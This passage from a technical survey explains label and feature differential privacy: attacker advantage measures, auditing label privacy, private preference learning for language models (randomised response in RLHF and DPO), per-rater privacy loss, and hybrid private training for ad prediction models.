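### Two measures of an attacker's gain

The 2024 study compares label averages with randomised labels by applying the same two measures to both. It assumes an attacker who knows how the labels depend on the features, as the baseline attacker of Wu and colleagues does, but does not know anyone's actual label.

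The additive advantage is the increase in the share of labels that this attacker can guess correctly. The multiplicative advantage is the change in the log-odds of one person's label:

log(Pr[yes | features, release] / Pr[no | features, release]) − log(Pr[yes | features] / Pr[no | features]).

Label DP limits the size of this change to ε, but for exact averages it has no limit.

When the features say nothing about the labels, the additive advantage of exact averages has a simple formula. If the share of positive labels in a group is α, the best attacker guesses the majority label for everyone in it and is wrong about a share min(α, 1 − α). Without the average, the error rate is min(p, 1 − p). The advantage is the difference between this and the expected value of min(α, 1 − α), and it is at most √(p(1 − p)/k). The formula gives these values:

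| Group size | Additive advantage, equally likely labels | Additive advantage, 3% clicks | Groups with no click, at 3% clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0009 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.0000003 | 78% |
| 64 | 0.05 | practically 0 | 14% |
| 512 | 0.02 | practically 0 | 0.00002% |

For groups of eight with 3% clicks, the additive advantage is negligible, but the multiplicative advantage is infinite for 78% of the records. The attacker would have guessed "no click" for nearly everyone anyway, and for those 78% the average raises the chance of being right from 97% to 100%.

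This certainty matters more for some labels than others. Few people mind if others know they ignored an ad. More might mind if the common answer were the sensitive one, as it might be in a survey of drug use among patients at an addiction clinic. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat both labels alike, although people may consider clicking an ad more revealing than not clicking.

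### The comparison on physics and click data

The study used two real prediction tasks. Higgs contains 11 million simulated particle collisions, and the model has to distinguish collisions that produce a Higgs boson from background events. The two classes are fairly balanced. KDD12, from a 2012 data-mining competition, contains ad impressions labelled by whether they were clicked, and clicks are rare. The study also measured the advantages on two synthetic datasets. The records' chances of a positive label were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first dataset and were usually low in the second, with a mean of about 6%.

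Nobody knows the true label probabilities for the real data, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues estimated them with a neural network trained on the original labels. From these estimates they calculated the optimal attacker's beliefs after each release. For averages, they used the Poisson binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total when every record has its own chance of being positive.

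They varied the group size from 1 to 512 and ε from 1/16 to 32, and trained ten models for every combination of privacy setting and learning rate. Models trained on averages used proportion matching, and those trained on randomised labels used a loss function corrected for the known error rate. They measured usefulness by AUC on test data.

On the Higgs data, randomised response with ε = 1, exact averages over groups of eight, and averages over groups of eight with geometric noise at ε = 1 all gave roughly the same AUC. They also had similar additive advantages, but their multiplicative advantages differed. Randomised response raised or lowered the log-odds of every record by exactly 1, and the noisy averages changed them by at most 1. Exact averages changed the log-odds of some records by much more, and by an infinite amount when all the labels in a group were identical. These extreme changes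 were more common on the click data.

The study then plotted AUC against each measure of advantage. For the multiplicative measure, it used the 98th percentile to leave out infinite values. By that measure, randomised response had the best trade-off on both datasets, and its lead over exact averages was larger on the click dataset. By the additive measure, the methods were about equal.

Leaving out the top 2% favours exact averages, but the 98th percentile can still be infinite. At a 3% click rate, this happens when groups contain fewer than about 130 records, because more than 2% of them then have no clicks.

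Grouping did not improve on randomised response when both had noise. On Higgs, groups of two or four did about as well for small ε, and larger groups did worse. For ε above 1 on Higgs, and for every ε on KDD12, even groups of two lowered accuracy. This is probably because averaging over a random group removes some of the noise but also some of the differences between records that the model learns from.

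The study's assumptions favour averaging, which makes this result stronger evidence against it. Exact averages protect a label only if the attacker doesn't know the other labels in the group, and the study assumes the attacker doesn't know them. It also assumes that nobody uses the same labels in a second release. Averaging still gained no clear advantage, and without these assumptions only the noisy methods have any guarantee.

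However, the study tested only random groups. *Learning from Aggregated Data* (2023) reports that a method using deliberately chosen, or curated, groups lost no accuracy when it learned from exact averages, and that it outperformed random groups. A privacy guarantee for curated groups still requires noise. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) also finds that making grouped data satisfy label DP increases error.

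### Auditing a model without changing its training

The two advantage measures require calculating how likely each possible release is for each label, which is feasible for averages and randomised response but not for a trained neural network. The measures also don't translate easily into a value of ε, because the attacker starts with a different chance of success for each record.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, by researchers at Meta, avoids both problems with a guessing game in which the attacker always starts with a 50% chance of being right. Unlike the planted-label test used on ALIBI and PATE-FM, it does not change the training data, so an outside auditor can apply it to a finished model. As described for the Criteo clicks, the attacker sees either a record's true training label or a substitute, and either guesses which it is or abstains. The substitutes come from the predictions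 of a second model, the proxy, which was not trained on those records.

If the trained model gives the label it is shown probability m and the proxy gives it probability q, the attacker calculates the score

(m − q) × (1 − q)².

A high score suggests a true training label. Suppose a picture is labelled "frog", and the model gives that label a probability of 95% while the proxy gives it 60%. The score is only 0.06, because any good model would recognise the frog. If the label is "truck", and the model gives it 50% while the proxy gives it 2%, the score is 0.46. The features hardly suggest a truck, so the model has probably memorised the label. The attacker guesses only where the score is far from zero, and the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

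For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the proxy on one half of the images and the audited model on the other. A company that regularly updates its model could use an earlier version as the proxy instead of training a separate one.

The audit assumes that the attacker can't tell substitutes from true labels without the audited model. A proxy that often labels obvious frogs as cats would break this assumption, and the audit would then count ordinary knowledge of frogs as leakage. The theory can allow for a gap τ between the two label distributions, but in a test on synthetic data, a τ of 0.01 pushed the measured ε almost to zero. The researchers therefore set τ to zero in their main experiments, arguing that the proxy is about as good as any model the attacker could train. The measured ε values are valid lower bounds only if that is true.

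On CIFAR-10, the audit gave these values:

| Method | Measured, no privacy | Measured, proven ε = 10 | Measured, proven ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage randomised response | 2.13 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 60.4% |
| One-stage with a prior from outside data | 2.26 | 1.86 | 0.90 | 87.9% |
| PATE-FM | 2.42 | 2.22 | 0.79 | 91.3% |
| ALIBI | 2.53 | 2.18 | 0.67 | 66.9% |

And on Criteo's click data:

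| Proven ε | One-stage randomised response | With noise correction | Two-stage training | PATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

### What the measured values can establish

All the measured values for private models are below the proven ε. A value clearly above it would point to a mistake in the proof or the code, and finding such mistakes is one of the main uses of audits. The rows and columns without privacy show how sensitive this test is. If a programmer forgot to add the noise on CIFAR-10, the audit would measure between 2.1 and 2.5, which would expose a false claim of ε = 1 but not one of ε = 10. On Criteo, the audit measured 1.3 to 1.6 for models without noise, so it would miss the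 same mistake whenever the claimed ε was 2 or more.

The audit can also raise false alarms. On synthetic data with randomised response, it overstated small values of ε when the attacker guessed on only 0.1% of the records, because so few guesses made the estimate unreliable. Guessing on 1% fixed this but made the bound looser for ε between 1 and 4. In the main experiments, the researchers tried every share from 1% to 100% and reported the highest result, which can also inflate the figures. With the share fixed at 1%, the values on CIFAR-10 were slightly lower, such as 1.98 instead of 2.13 for one-stage training without privacy.

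An audit can also rank methods by how well they resist a particular attack. At ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, one-stage randomised response leaked least but was the least accurate. Without privacy or at ε = 10, most differences between methods were no larger than the spread of about 0.2 to 0.3 between repetitions of the game. Those repetitions drew new substitutes for the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would change with retraining.

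Measured leakage can vary widely with the attack used, so an audit that relies on a weak attack can greatly understate it. For a tweet sentiment classifier trained without privacy protection, the observational audit measured 2.34, while two membership inference attacks measured 0.72 and 2.52.

An audit cannot replace a proof. It would return a finite number even for a model trained on exact group averages, although averaging guarantees no finite ε.

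## Private human preferences in language model training

Companies tune language models on records of human preferences. A typical record contains a prompt, two answers, and a paid rater's or chatbot user's choice of the better one. If the two answers take opposite sides on a political issue, the choice suggests where that person stands. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the example of investment advisers who disclose their own strategies and appetite for risk when they compare recommendations.

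Label DP fits preference records if the choice is treated as the label and the prompt and answers as the features. Neighbouring datasets then differ only in one person's choice between two answers. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) treats the prompts as public because they usually come from an existing collection. In OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, for example, the prompts are public Reddit posts and the answers are summaries written by a model.

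### Flipping the choices and correcting the loss

With two possible labels, randomised response keeps the true choice with probability α = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise flips it. At ε = 1, α is 73%. Raters can do this on their own devices, so nobody else needs to see their true choices.

The usual way to learn from such choices is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Let Δ be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people prefer A with probability

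σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ).

A gap Δ of 0 means A and B are equally popular, and a gap of 2.2 means 90% of people prefer A. If the recorded choice is A, the training loss is −log σ(Δ).

After flipping, the probability that the recorded choice is A becomes

p̃ = α · σ(Δ) + (1 − α) · (1 − σ(Δ)).

At ε = 1, a 90% preference for one answer appears as 68% in the recorded choices. A reward model that treats the flipped choices as true will learn a reward gap of 0.78 instead of 2.2. Even if everyone prefers A, the model will learn a gap of only ε, because only a share α = σ(ε) of the recorded choices will favor A. With enough data, it still ranks the answers correctly, but it underestimates how much better one is than another.

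One correction is to replace σ(Δ) with p̃ in the loss, so that the model fits the noisy choices while its scores describe the true choices. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) train their reward model this way in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan instead look for a loss that equals the true loss on average over the flips. Write L(A) and L(B) for the ordinary losses when the recorded choice is A or B, and M(A) and M(B) for the corrected ones. They must satisfy

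α · M(A) + (1 − α) · M(B) = L(A),

α · M(B) + (1 − α) · M(A) = L(B).

Solving these gives

M(A) = [α · L(A) − (1 − α) · L(B)] / (2α − 1).

In the logistic model, L(B) − L(A) is simply Δ, so this reduces to

M(A) = −log σ(Δ) − Δ / (e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1 the extra term is −0.58Δ. It pushes the scores further towards the recorded choice, which makes up for the flipped records that push them the wrong way. The published loss is this loss multiplied by 2α − 1, which doesn't change the scores that minimize it.

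With the extra term, M(A) falls without limit as Δ grows, so a large network could keep lowering its training loss by memorising individual noisy choices. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out by limiting the size of the model's parameters. The loss based on p̃ can't fall below −log α, but they could prove a good error bound for it only when ε was larger than the largest gap the model allowed. Weng, He and Zhou later proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) that this loss is close to optimal at every ε, so the theory no longer favours the second correction.

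Both corrections also work for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that tunes the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by taking the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become since tuning began and multiplying by a constant. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the unbiased correction to DPO.

### How much more data a smaller ε requires

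Wu, Thareja and colleagues show that n flipped choices are worth about as much as

(2α − 1)² · n = [(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)]² · n

true ones. Leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| ε | True choices kept | Flipped choices equivalent to 10,000 true ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 4,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 167,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 46,800 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 17,200 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10,800 |

For small ε, halving it roughly quadruples the data required. The same factor appears in the earlier result of Chowdhury and colleagues, who bounded the error in the parameters of a linear reward model. With d parameters, the error is of the order

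[(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)] · √(d/n),

and they prove that no method in the local setting can do much better. Wu, Thareja and colleagues bound the quality of the tuned language model instead, measured by its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The shortfall from the best possible value shrinks like 1/[(e^ε − 1)²n] for ε up to 1, and their lower bound has the same dependence on ε and n. Their upper bound also grows if the answers in the dataset differ too much from those a well-tuned model would give.

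With a trusted curator, who can add noise once to the whole loss function, the extra error shrinks like 1/(εn) rather than 1/(ε√n). In large datasets, it is therefore negligible next to the sampling error. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) likewise finds that label DP does not reduce the exponential rate at which its algorithm's error falls when the dataset is large enough.

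Local flipping also makes the data easier to sabotage. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves that false choices do more harm when inserted after the flipping than before it. Flipping dilutes the choices already in the data, and the correction restores their weight, but it also inflates any false choice inserted afterwards. In the bounds of Weng and colleagues, such a choice has (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) times the effect of one inserted before the flipping, or about four times at ε = 0.5. A dishonest rater who controls the device that does the flipping can exploit this.

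### Experiments on language models

Wu, Thareja and colleagues tuned Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model on 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful assistants. Its win rate on the test set was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. The model scored 53.8% before tuning and 70.4% after DPO without privacy.

By the formula above, the comparisons were equivalent to about 97 true ones at ε = 0.1 and 2,300 at ε = 0.5, so the model unsurprisingly learned little. Privacy may not explain the whole gap to 70.4%, because the private models used a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and the experiment did not test a non-private version of that method.

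Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, describe their method, PrivDPO, as adding noise to a number inside the gradient rather than to the label. This is equivalent to flipping the choice and correcting the loss, because differentiating the unbiased loss M gives exactly their two possible updates, with the same probabilities. Their comparison of PrivDPO with uncorrected flipping therefore measures the effect of the correction. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, on test data from Anthropic's collection of 161,000 comparisons. Guessing would score 50%.

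| Model | Uncorrected, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, the corrected models lost between one and three percentage points. The correction had a larger effect on the score gaps, consistent with the derivation. For Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 1, the average gap on test pairs was 0.11 without the correction, 0.32 with it, and 0.39 in non-private training. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 rated PrivDPO's written answers above those of non-private DPO in 40% to 49% of cases.

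The method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 65.2% at ε = 0.5, compared with 55.5% for uncorrected flipping. DP-SGD did far worse, reaching 55% on Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 16 and taking six times as long as ordinary DPO, although its guarantee also covered the text.

PrivDPO draws fresh noise each time it uses a record, so a second pass over the data doubles ε. Randomizing each choice once before training and then using the loss M keeps ε fixed, because every pass only post-processes the randomized choices.

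The correction was less effective in other experiments. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped between 10% and 30% of the choices, which corresponds to ε between about 2.2 and 0.85. A model trained by DPO on the flipped choices won an average of 40.7% of comparisons against one trained by DPO on the true choices, and the unbiased correction raised this only to 45.3%. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to choices that look unreliable, won 53% to 55% at every flip rate. It is a promising alternative to the correction because, like the noise-tolerant image classifiers, it could be combined with randomised response.

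Developers can easily lose the privacy guarantee before private training begins. They usually start by training the model to imitate the preferred answers, which uses the true choices without noise. Jiang and colleagues avoid this leak by training on both answers equally. Wu, Thareja and colleagues trained their starting model on a set of preferred answers that is the same size as their set of comparisons. If both sets come from the same records, the stated ε does not cover the finished model.

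Jiang and colleagues also tested for memorisation. They measured how much tuning improved an attacker's guesses about training choices, and subtracted the improvement on test choices. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points for ordinary DPO and less than 1 for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. Uncorrected flipping gave about the same result as PrivDPO, so the correction did not noticeably increase leakage to this fairly simple attack.

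### Many choices from one rater

All these values of ε apply to a single choice, but raters usually make more than one. MultiPref, a preference dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has 10,461 comparisons with four choices each, from 227 raters, an average of 184 choices per rater.

If a rater made m choices, each with a guarantee of ε, the rater's choices together have a guarantee of only mε, a property called group privacy. Changing one choice gives a neighbouring dataset and changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so changing all m changes it by a factor of at most e^(mε). This bound is exact for someone who sees the flipped choices, because m independent flips can each contribute the full factor.

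If a rater's politics determine every choice, a majority vote over the flipped choices at ε = 1 reveals those politics with 73% accuracy from one choice, 88% from five and 99% from 25. To keep the guarantee for the whole person at ε = 1, each choice must get only 1/m of it:

| Choices per rater | Total ε at 1 per choice | ε per choice for a total of 1 | True choices kept | Flipped choices per true one |
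|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 50.5% | 10,000 |
| 184 | 184 | 0.0054 | 50.1% | 135,000 |

On this calculation, the roughly 42,000 choices in MultiPref would be worth less than one true choice. Using only one choice from each rater, at ε = 1, would be worth about 48 true choices. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that, with a fixed number of raters and a fixed ε for each person, the error bound for randomised response grows with the square root of m, the number of choices per rater. There are m times as many choices, but each is worth only about 1/m² as much.

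Their alternative needs a trusted curator, who averages the gradients from each rater's choices, discards raters whose average is far from the others, and adds noise to the combined result. A rater's average varies less as the number of choices per rater, m, grows, so the curator can add less noise and the error bound falls. They tested this on Reddit summaries with 1,800 raters and 50 choices each. At ε = 3 per rater, summaries from every private method they tried lost to the starting model's summaries more often than they won. At ε = 8, their method won 63% of the time with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but that ε would let an attacker go from 10% to 99.7% certainty about a rater's choices.

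A dataset can also contain the same secret several times even if no rater made several choices. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B to predict typical answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics and gender roles. They rewrote each question 20 times, gave every version the same summary answer and applied randomised response to each record. Since 20 records contain one secret, the privacy loss for that answer is 20ε. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy loss for a respondent who contributes n records is nε, but leave this problem to future work.

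Randomised response gave the lowest error at most values of ε in their tests, ahead of DP-SGD. It matched training without privacy only at around ε = 10. They calculate that at ε = 9 it would change, on average, fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels.

### When the prompt is the secret

Protecting only the choice is reasonable for a paid rater who compares summaries of public posts. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot user who is asked to pick the better of two answers, because the user supplies the prompt as well as the choice, and may do so many times. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preferences from users in this way and tracking each user's history of choices to judge how attentive they are.

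A user who asks how to tell an employer about an HIV diagnosis discloses far more in the question than in choosing between two polite replies. Label DP does not limit what the model reveals about the question. Training on both answers equally leaks nothing about the choice, but it still uses the conversation without noise. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that prompts in Anthropic's preference data, a standard test set for these methods, can resemble real questions about health, law or money. Jiang and colleagues state that protecting the choice is not enough if the prompts or answers are sensitive.

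In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) protect the whole record instead. Their method converts each private record into a vector representing the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. It groups similar vectors and trains a small reward model for each group, with full DP at every step. A language model then writes several answers to each public prompt, and the reward models pick the best and worst to form new preference pairs. Developers can tune any model on these pairs without further privacy loss.

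At ε = 2, Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 56.5% after tuning on the synthetic pairs and 37.0% after tuning on the real data. Some of that improvement may come from the quality of the newly written answers rather than from what the reward models learned about people's preferences. Still, the result suggests that prompts can be protected without ruining the tuned model, if a trusted party can hold the raw conversations and suitable public prompts exist.

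## Protecting chosen features with a proof: ad models and feature-level differential privacy

Label DP treats every feature as known to the attacker and full DP treats every feature as secret, but many datasets contain both kinds. For example, an ad network might want to predict whether a person who sees an ad for running shoes will buy them. The network knows which publisher's site showed the ad and when. The shop knows that the person put the same shoes in a cart last week and left without paying, which is more useful for the prediction. The network would like its model to use this fact, but a table that joins cart contents to page visits would let the network track people across sites.

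Label DP isn't enough here, because it allows the model to reveal the cart. The ad network could drop the cart column and protect only the purchase, or it could train with full DP, which adds noise to protect even the features the network already knows. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee between label DP and full DP. Neighbouring datasets may differ in one record's secret features, its label or both, but not in its known features.

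### The Hybrid algorithm

Their algorithm, Hybrid, uses a neural network with three parts. One part turns the known features into a vector, another does the same for the secret features, and a common part turns the two vectors into a prediction. Training has two phases:

1. Apply randomised response to the labels with privacy loss ε₁. Put zeros in place of the vector for the secret features, and train the rest of the network on the known features and the noisy labels.
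2. Bring back the secret features and the true labels, and train the whole network with DP-SGD, with privacy loss ε₂.

The first phase is ordinary label DP, so it needs no noise in the gradients. It corrects the loss for flipped labels with the same unbiased formula that Chowdhury and colleagues used for flipped preferences. DP-SGD then starts from a network that already uses the known features, so it mainly has to learn what the secret features add.

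Both phases use the label, so the total privacy loss is ε = ε₁ + ε₂. Chua and colleagues split it by the rule

ε₁ = min(0.6ε, 3), ε₂ = ε − ε₁.

For ε = 3, 60% of the budget is 1.8, which is below the cap of 3, so DP-SGD gets the remaining 1.2. For ε = 8, 60% would be 4.8, so the cap applies and DP-SGD gets the remaining 5.

| Total ε | ε₁ for the labels | True labels kept in phase 1 | ε₂ for DP-SGD |
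|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 85.8% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 95.3% | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 95.3% | 5 |

The cap makes sense because randomised response already keeps 95% of the labels at ε₁ = 3, so giving it a larger share of the privacy budget would help little. Chua and colleagues found that the accuracy of randomised response fell quickly when ε₁ was below 3.

This design protects the cart better than the purchase. If only Alice's cart changes, the first phase produces exactly the same distribution of models, because it never uses the cart column. The cart's guarantee therefore depends only on ε₂, which is 1.2 of the total ε = 3.

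### Results on three advertising datasets

Chua and colleagues compared Hybrid with randomised response without the secret features and with DP-SGD on all features. Both baselines are special cases of Hybrid that use the whole privacy budget in one phase.

The researchers used two public datasets from Criteo, one with 16 million impressions labelled by whether they led to a sale and one with about 40 million labelled by clicks. A third dataset, from a commercial app store, is private and records whether an ad click led to a conversion. The researchers didn't know what Criteo's features mean, so they arbitrarily chose two of the ten features in the sales data and every even-numbered feature in the click data to be secret.

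The table shows the increase in 1 − AUC relative to a model trained without privacy. 1 − AUC is the share of pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order, so a smaller increase is better.

| Dataset and method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo sales: randomised response | 22.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| Criteo sales: DP-SGD | 15.1% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
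| Criteo sales: Hybrid | 9.9% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Criteo clicks: randomised response | 14.1% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Criteo clicks: DP-SGD | 22.1% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 17.0% |
| Criteo clicks: Hybrid | 15.4% | 9.0% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| App store: randomised response | 11.6% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| App store: DP-SGD | 9.4% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| App store: Hybrid | 8.8% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

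The absolute differences are modest. On the sales data, AUC was 0.841 without privacy. At ε = 3, it was 0.833 with Hybrid, 0.824 with DP-SGD and 0.821 with randomised response.

At ε = 50, randomised response flips practically no labels, so nearly all its remaining loss comes from discarding the secret features. On the sales data that loss is 10.5%, and Hybrid recovers most of it, but it recovers much less on the click data. This is probably partly because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, and the click model has about 78 million parameters, compared with half a million for the sales model.

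Another reason is that training was short. DP-SGD takes a lot of computation, so in these experiments it made at most three passes over the data. When Chua and colleagues repeated the click experiment with 64 passes, the loss at ε = 3 fell from 20.1% to 7.9% for DP-SGD and from 9.0% to 6.4% for Hybrid. But at ε = 1, DP-SGD alone did better than Hybrid, with a loss of 9.7% against 12.9%. Since DP-SGD alone is Hybrid with ε₁ = 0, the 60% rule must have been a poor split in that case.

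They also tested a guarantee covering all of a user's impressions together on the sales data. At ε = 3, keeping one impression per user gave the best results, and Hybrid's loss was 4.0%. This is lower than the 5.3% for single impressions, even though protecting a whole user is harder. The likely reason is again the length of training. The researchers kept the number of steps fixed, so with fewer impressions, the model trained on each one more often.

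Any better method for label DP could replace randomised response in the first phase. Chua and colleagues suggest this as future work, particularly for small ε.

### What happened to the browser interfaces

This research grew out of web browsers' plans to restrict third-party cookies, identifiers that one company can read on many sites. Ad companies have long used these cookies to link a cart on a shop's site to an ad on a newspaper's site. Safari and Firefox restricted them, and Chrome intended to follow. As a replacement, Google built a set of interfaces called the Privacy Sandbox. One of these, Protected Audience, kept a person's shopping interests in the browser and ran the ad auction there. Another, Attribution Reporting, sent advertisers noisy reports of sales.

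In mid-2024 Google announced that Chrome would keep third-party cookies after all. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting and several other interfaces, citing low adoption (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Jensen, 2025) reported that Protected Audience ran on 0.22% of page loads and that virtually none of its auctions had a winner.

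Advertisers had lost interest before the announcement. Grib, Verna and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) and saw the share using Protected Audience drop from about 8% in June 2025 to almost nothing by early August. Three quarters of websites still used ordinary third-party cookies. Google had planned to remove both interfaces in Chrome 150, in July 2026, but its release notes for *Chrome 153* (2026), dated September, still describe them as planned for deprecation and removal.

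In Chrome, an ad network can often still use a cookie to link the cart to the ad, so a guarantee that hides the cart from the network has little practical effect. The guarantee can still hide the cart from outsiders who get hold of the trained model. The original problem remains in browsers that block such links. Google says it will work with other browser makers on a common standard for measuring ad sales.

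### Defining the public part of any record

Known and secret columns are easy to separate in a table of ad impressions. But in a photograph of a car, the secret may be the number plate, whose position varies between pictures. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases with a function Ψ that extracts the public part of a record. For the car, Ψ(x) could be the photograph x with the plate blurred.

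Feature DP relative to Ψ uses the usual (ε, δ) inequality, but two datasets are neighbours only if they differ in a single record, x in one and x′ in the other, with Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′). Swapping one plate for another must therefore have little effect on the trained model, but swapping the car may have a large effect.

Different choices of Ψ give familiar guarantees. If Ψ(x) is the same for every record, nothing is public and the guarantee is full DP. If Ψ returns all the features but not the label, the guarantee is label DP. If Ψ returns the publisher's site and the time of the ad, the guarantee is that of Chua and colleagues.

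This definition is based on replacing one record with another, whereas most work on full DP reports ε for adding or removing a record. The add-or-remove convention seems impossible here, because an algorithm that may publish everyone's blurred photograph also reveals how many people there are. Mahloujifar and colleagues get round this with a simulator, a device from cryptography, which receives every other record in full but only the public part of Alice's. Feature DP requires that the simulator can produce an output whose distribution is within the usual (ε, δ) limits of the real one. Nobody has to run the simulator, since it is only part of the definition. As with full DP, a guarantee of ε in this form implies about 2ε for replacement.

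### Why it limits attribute inference but not identification

The simulator also makes it easy to see what an attacker can gain. Suppose the attacker knows the public part of Alice's record and everyone else's record in full, and let b be the probability that the attacker's best guess at her secret is right without the model. The simulator's output contains nothing about the secret, so an attacker who sees only that output is still right with probability at most b. The real model can raise this to at most

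e^ε · b + δ.

For a number plate, b may be tiny. If a million plates are equally likely given the rest of the picture, an attacker who sees a model with ε = 8 has at most a 0.3% chance of naming the right one, ignoring δ. For a yes-or-no secret such as the cart, the attacker could be almost certain of the answer at the same ε. Whether a large ε is useful therefore depends on how many plausible values the secret has.

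Full DP and feature DP with the same ε limit attribute inference equally. Mahloujifar and colleagues stress that the two values of ε are comparable only for this threat. Like label DP, feature DP doesn't limit membership inference. It also doesn't prevent anyone from identifying a person by the public part of the data. Their example is a photograph of the Batmobile, whose owner is obvious without the license plate.

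The guarantee also depends on Ψ being right. If software blurs the plates and misses one, that plate belongs to the public part and the proof doesn't cover it.

### Adding noise only to what the public part cannot explain

DP-SGD adds noise to the whole gradient, although much of that gradient may depend only on public data. Mahloujifar and colleagues separate the two by choosing a public loss ℓ′ that needs only Ψ(x), and writing the true loss as

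ℓ(x) = [ℓ(x) − ℓ′(Ψ(x))] + ℓ′(Ψ(x)).

Only the difference in square brackets depends on the secret. If the public loss is a good approximation, the gradient of this difference is small, so less noise is enough to hide it.

Logistic regression with secret labels shows how this works. The gradient for a record with features x is x multiplied by (p − y), where p lists the predicted class probabilities and y is the one-hot label. Anyone who knows the features can calculate xp, so only −xy needs noise. If x has length at most 1, the full gradient can have length up to √2 but the private part only up to 1, so the noise needs only half the variance.

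Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch in which each record appears with probability p, compute the gradient of the private difference for each record, and clip it to length τ.
2. Draw a separate batch and compute the gradient of the public loss, without clipping or noise.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the private gradients, combine them with the public gradient and take the step.

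The second batch is necessary because, as in LabelDP-Pro, a public gradient from the private batch could reveal who was in it. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that random sampling alone doesn't always strengthen feature DP.

With separate batches, the privacy accounting is the same as for DP-SGD. It assumes an attacker who watches every step and tries to tell whether the algorithm used Alice's full record or only its public part. If the algorithm used only the public part, the attacker sees noise centred on 0 at each step. If it used the full record, the noise is shifted by up to τ with probability p and otherwise centred on 0. The accounting calculates how reliably any attacker could tell these two cases apart after all T steps, and converts the result into ε and δ. The required noise is proportional to τ and p, and grows roughly with the square root of T. The size of the public gradient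 doesn't affect the calculation.

Training on the public part alone uses none of the privacy budget, so a developer can do as much of it as they like before the first private step.

### Experiments with purchases, clicks and blurred photographs

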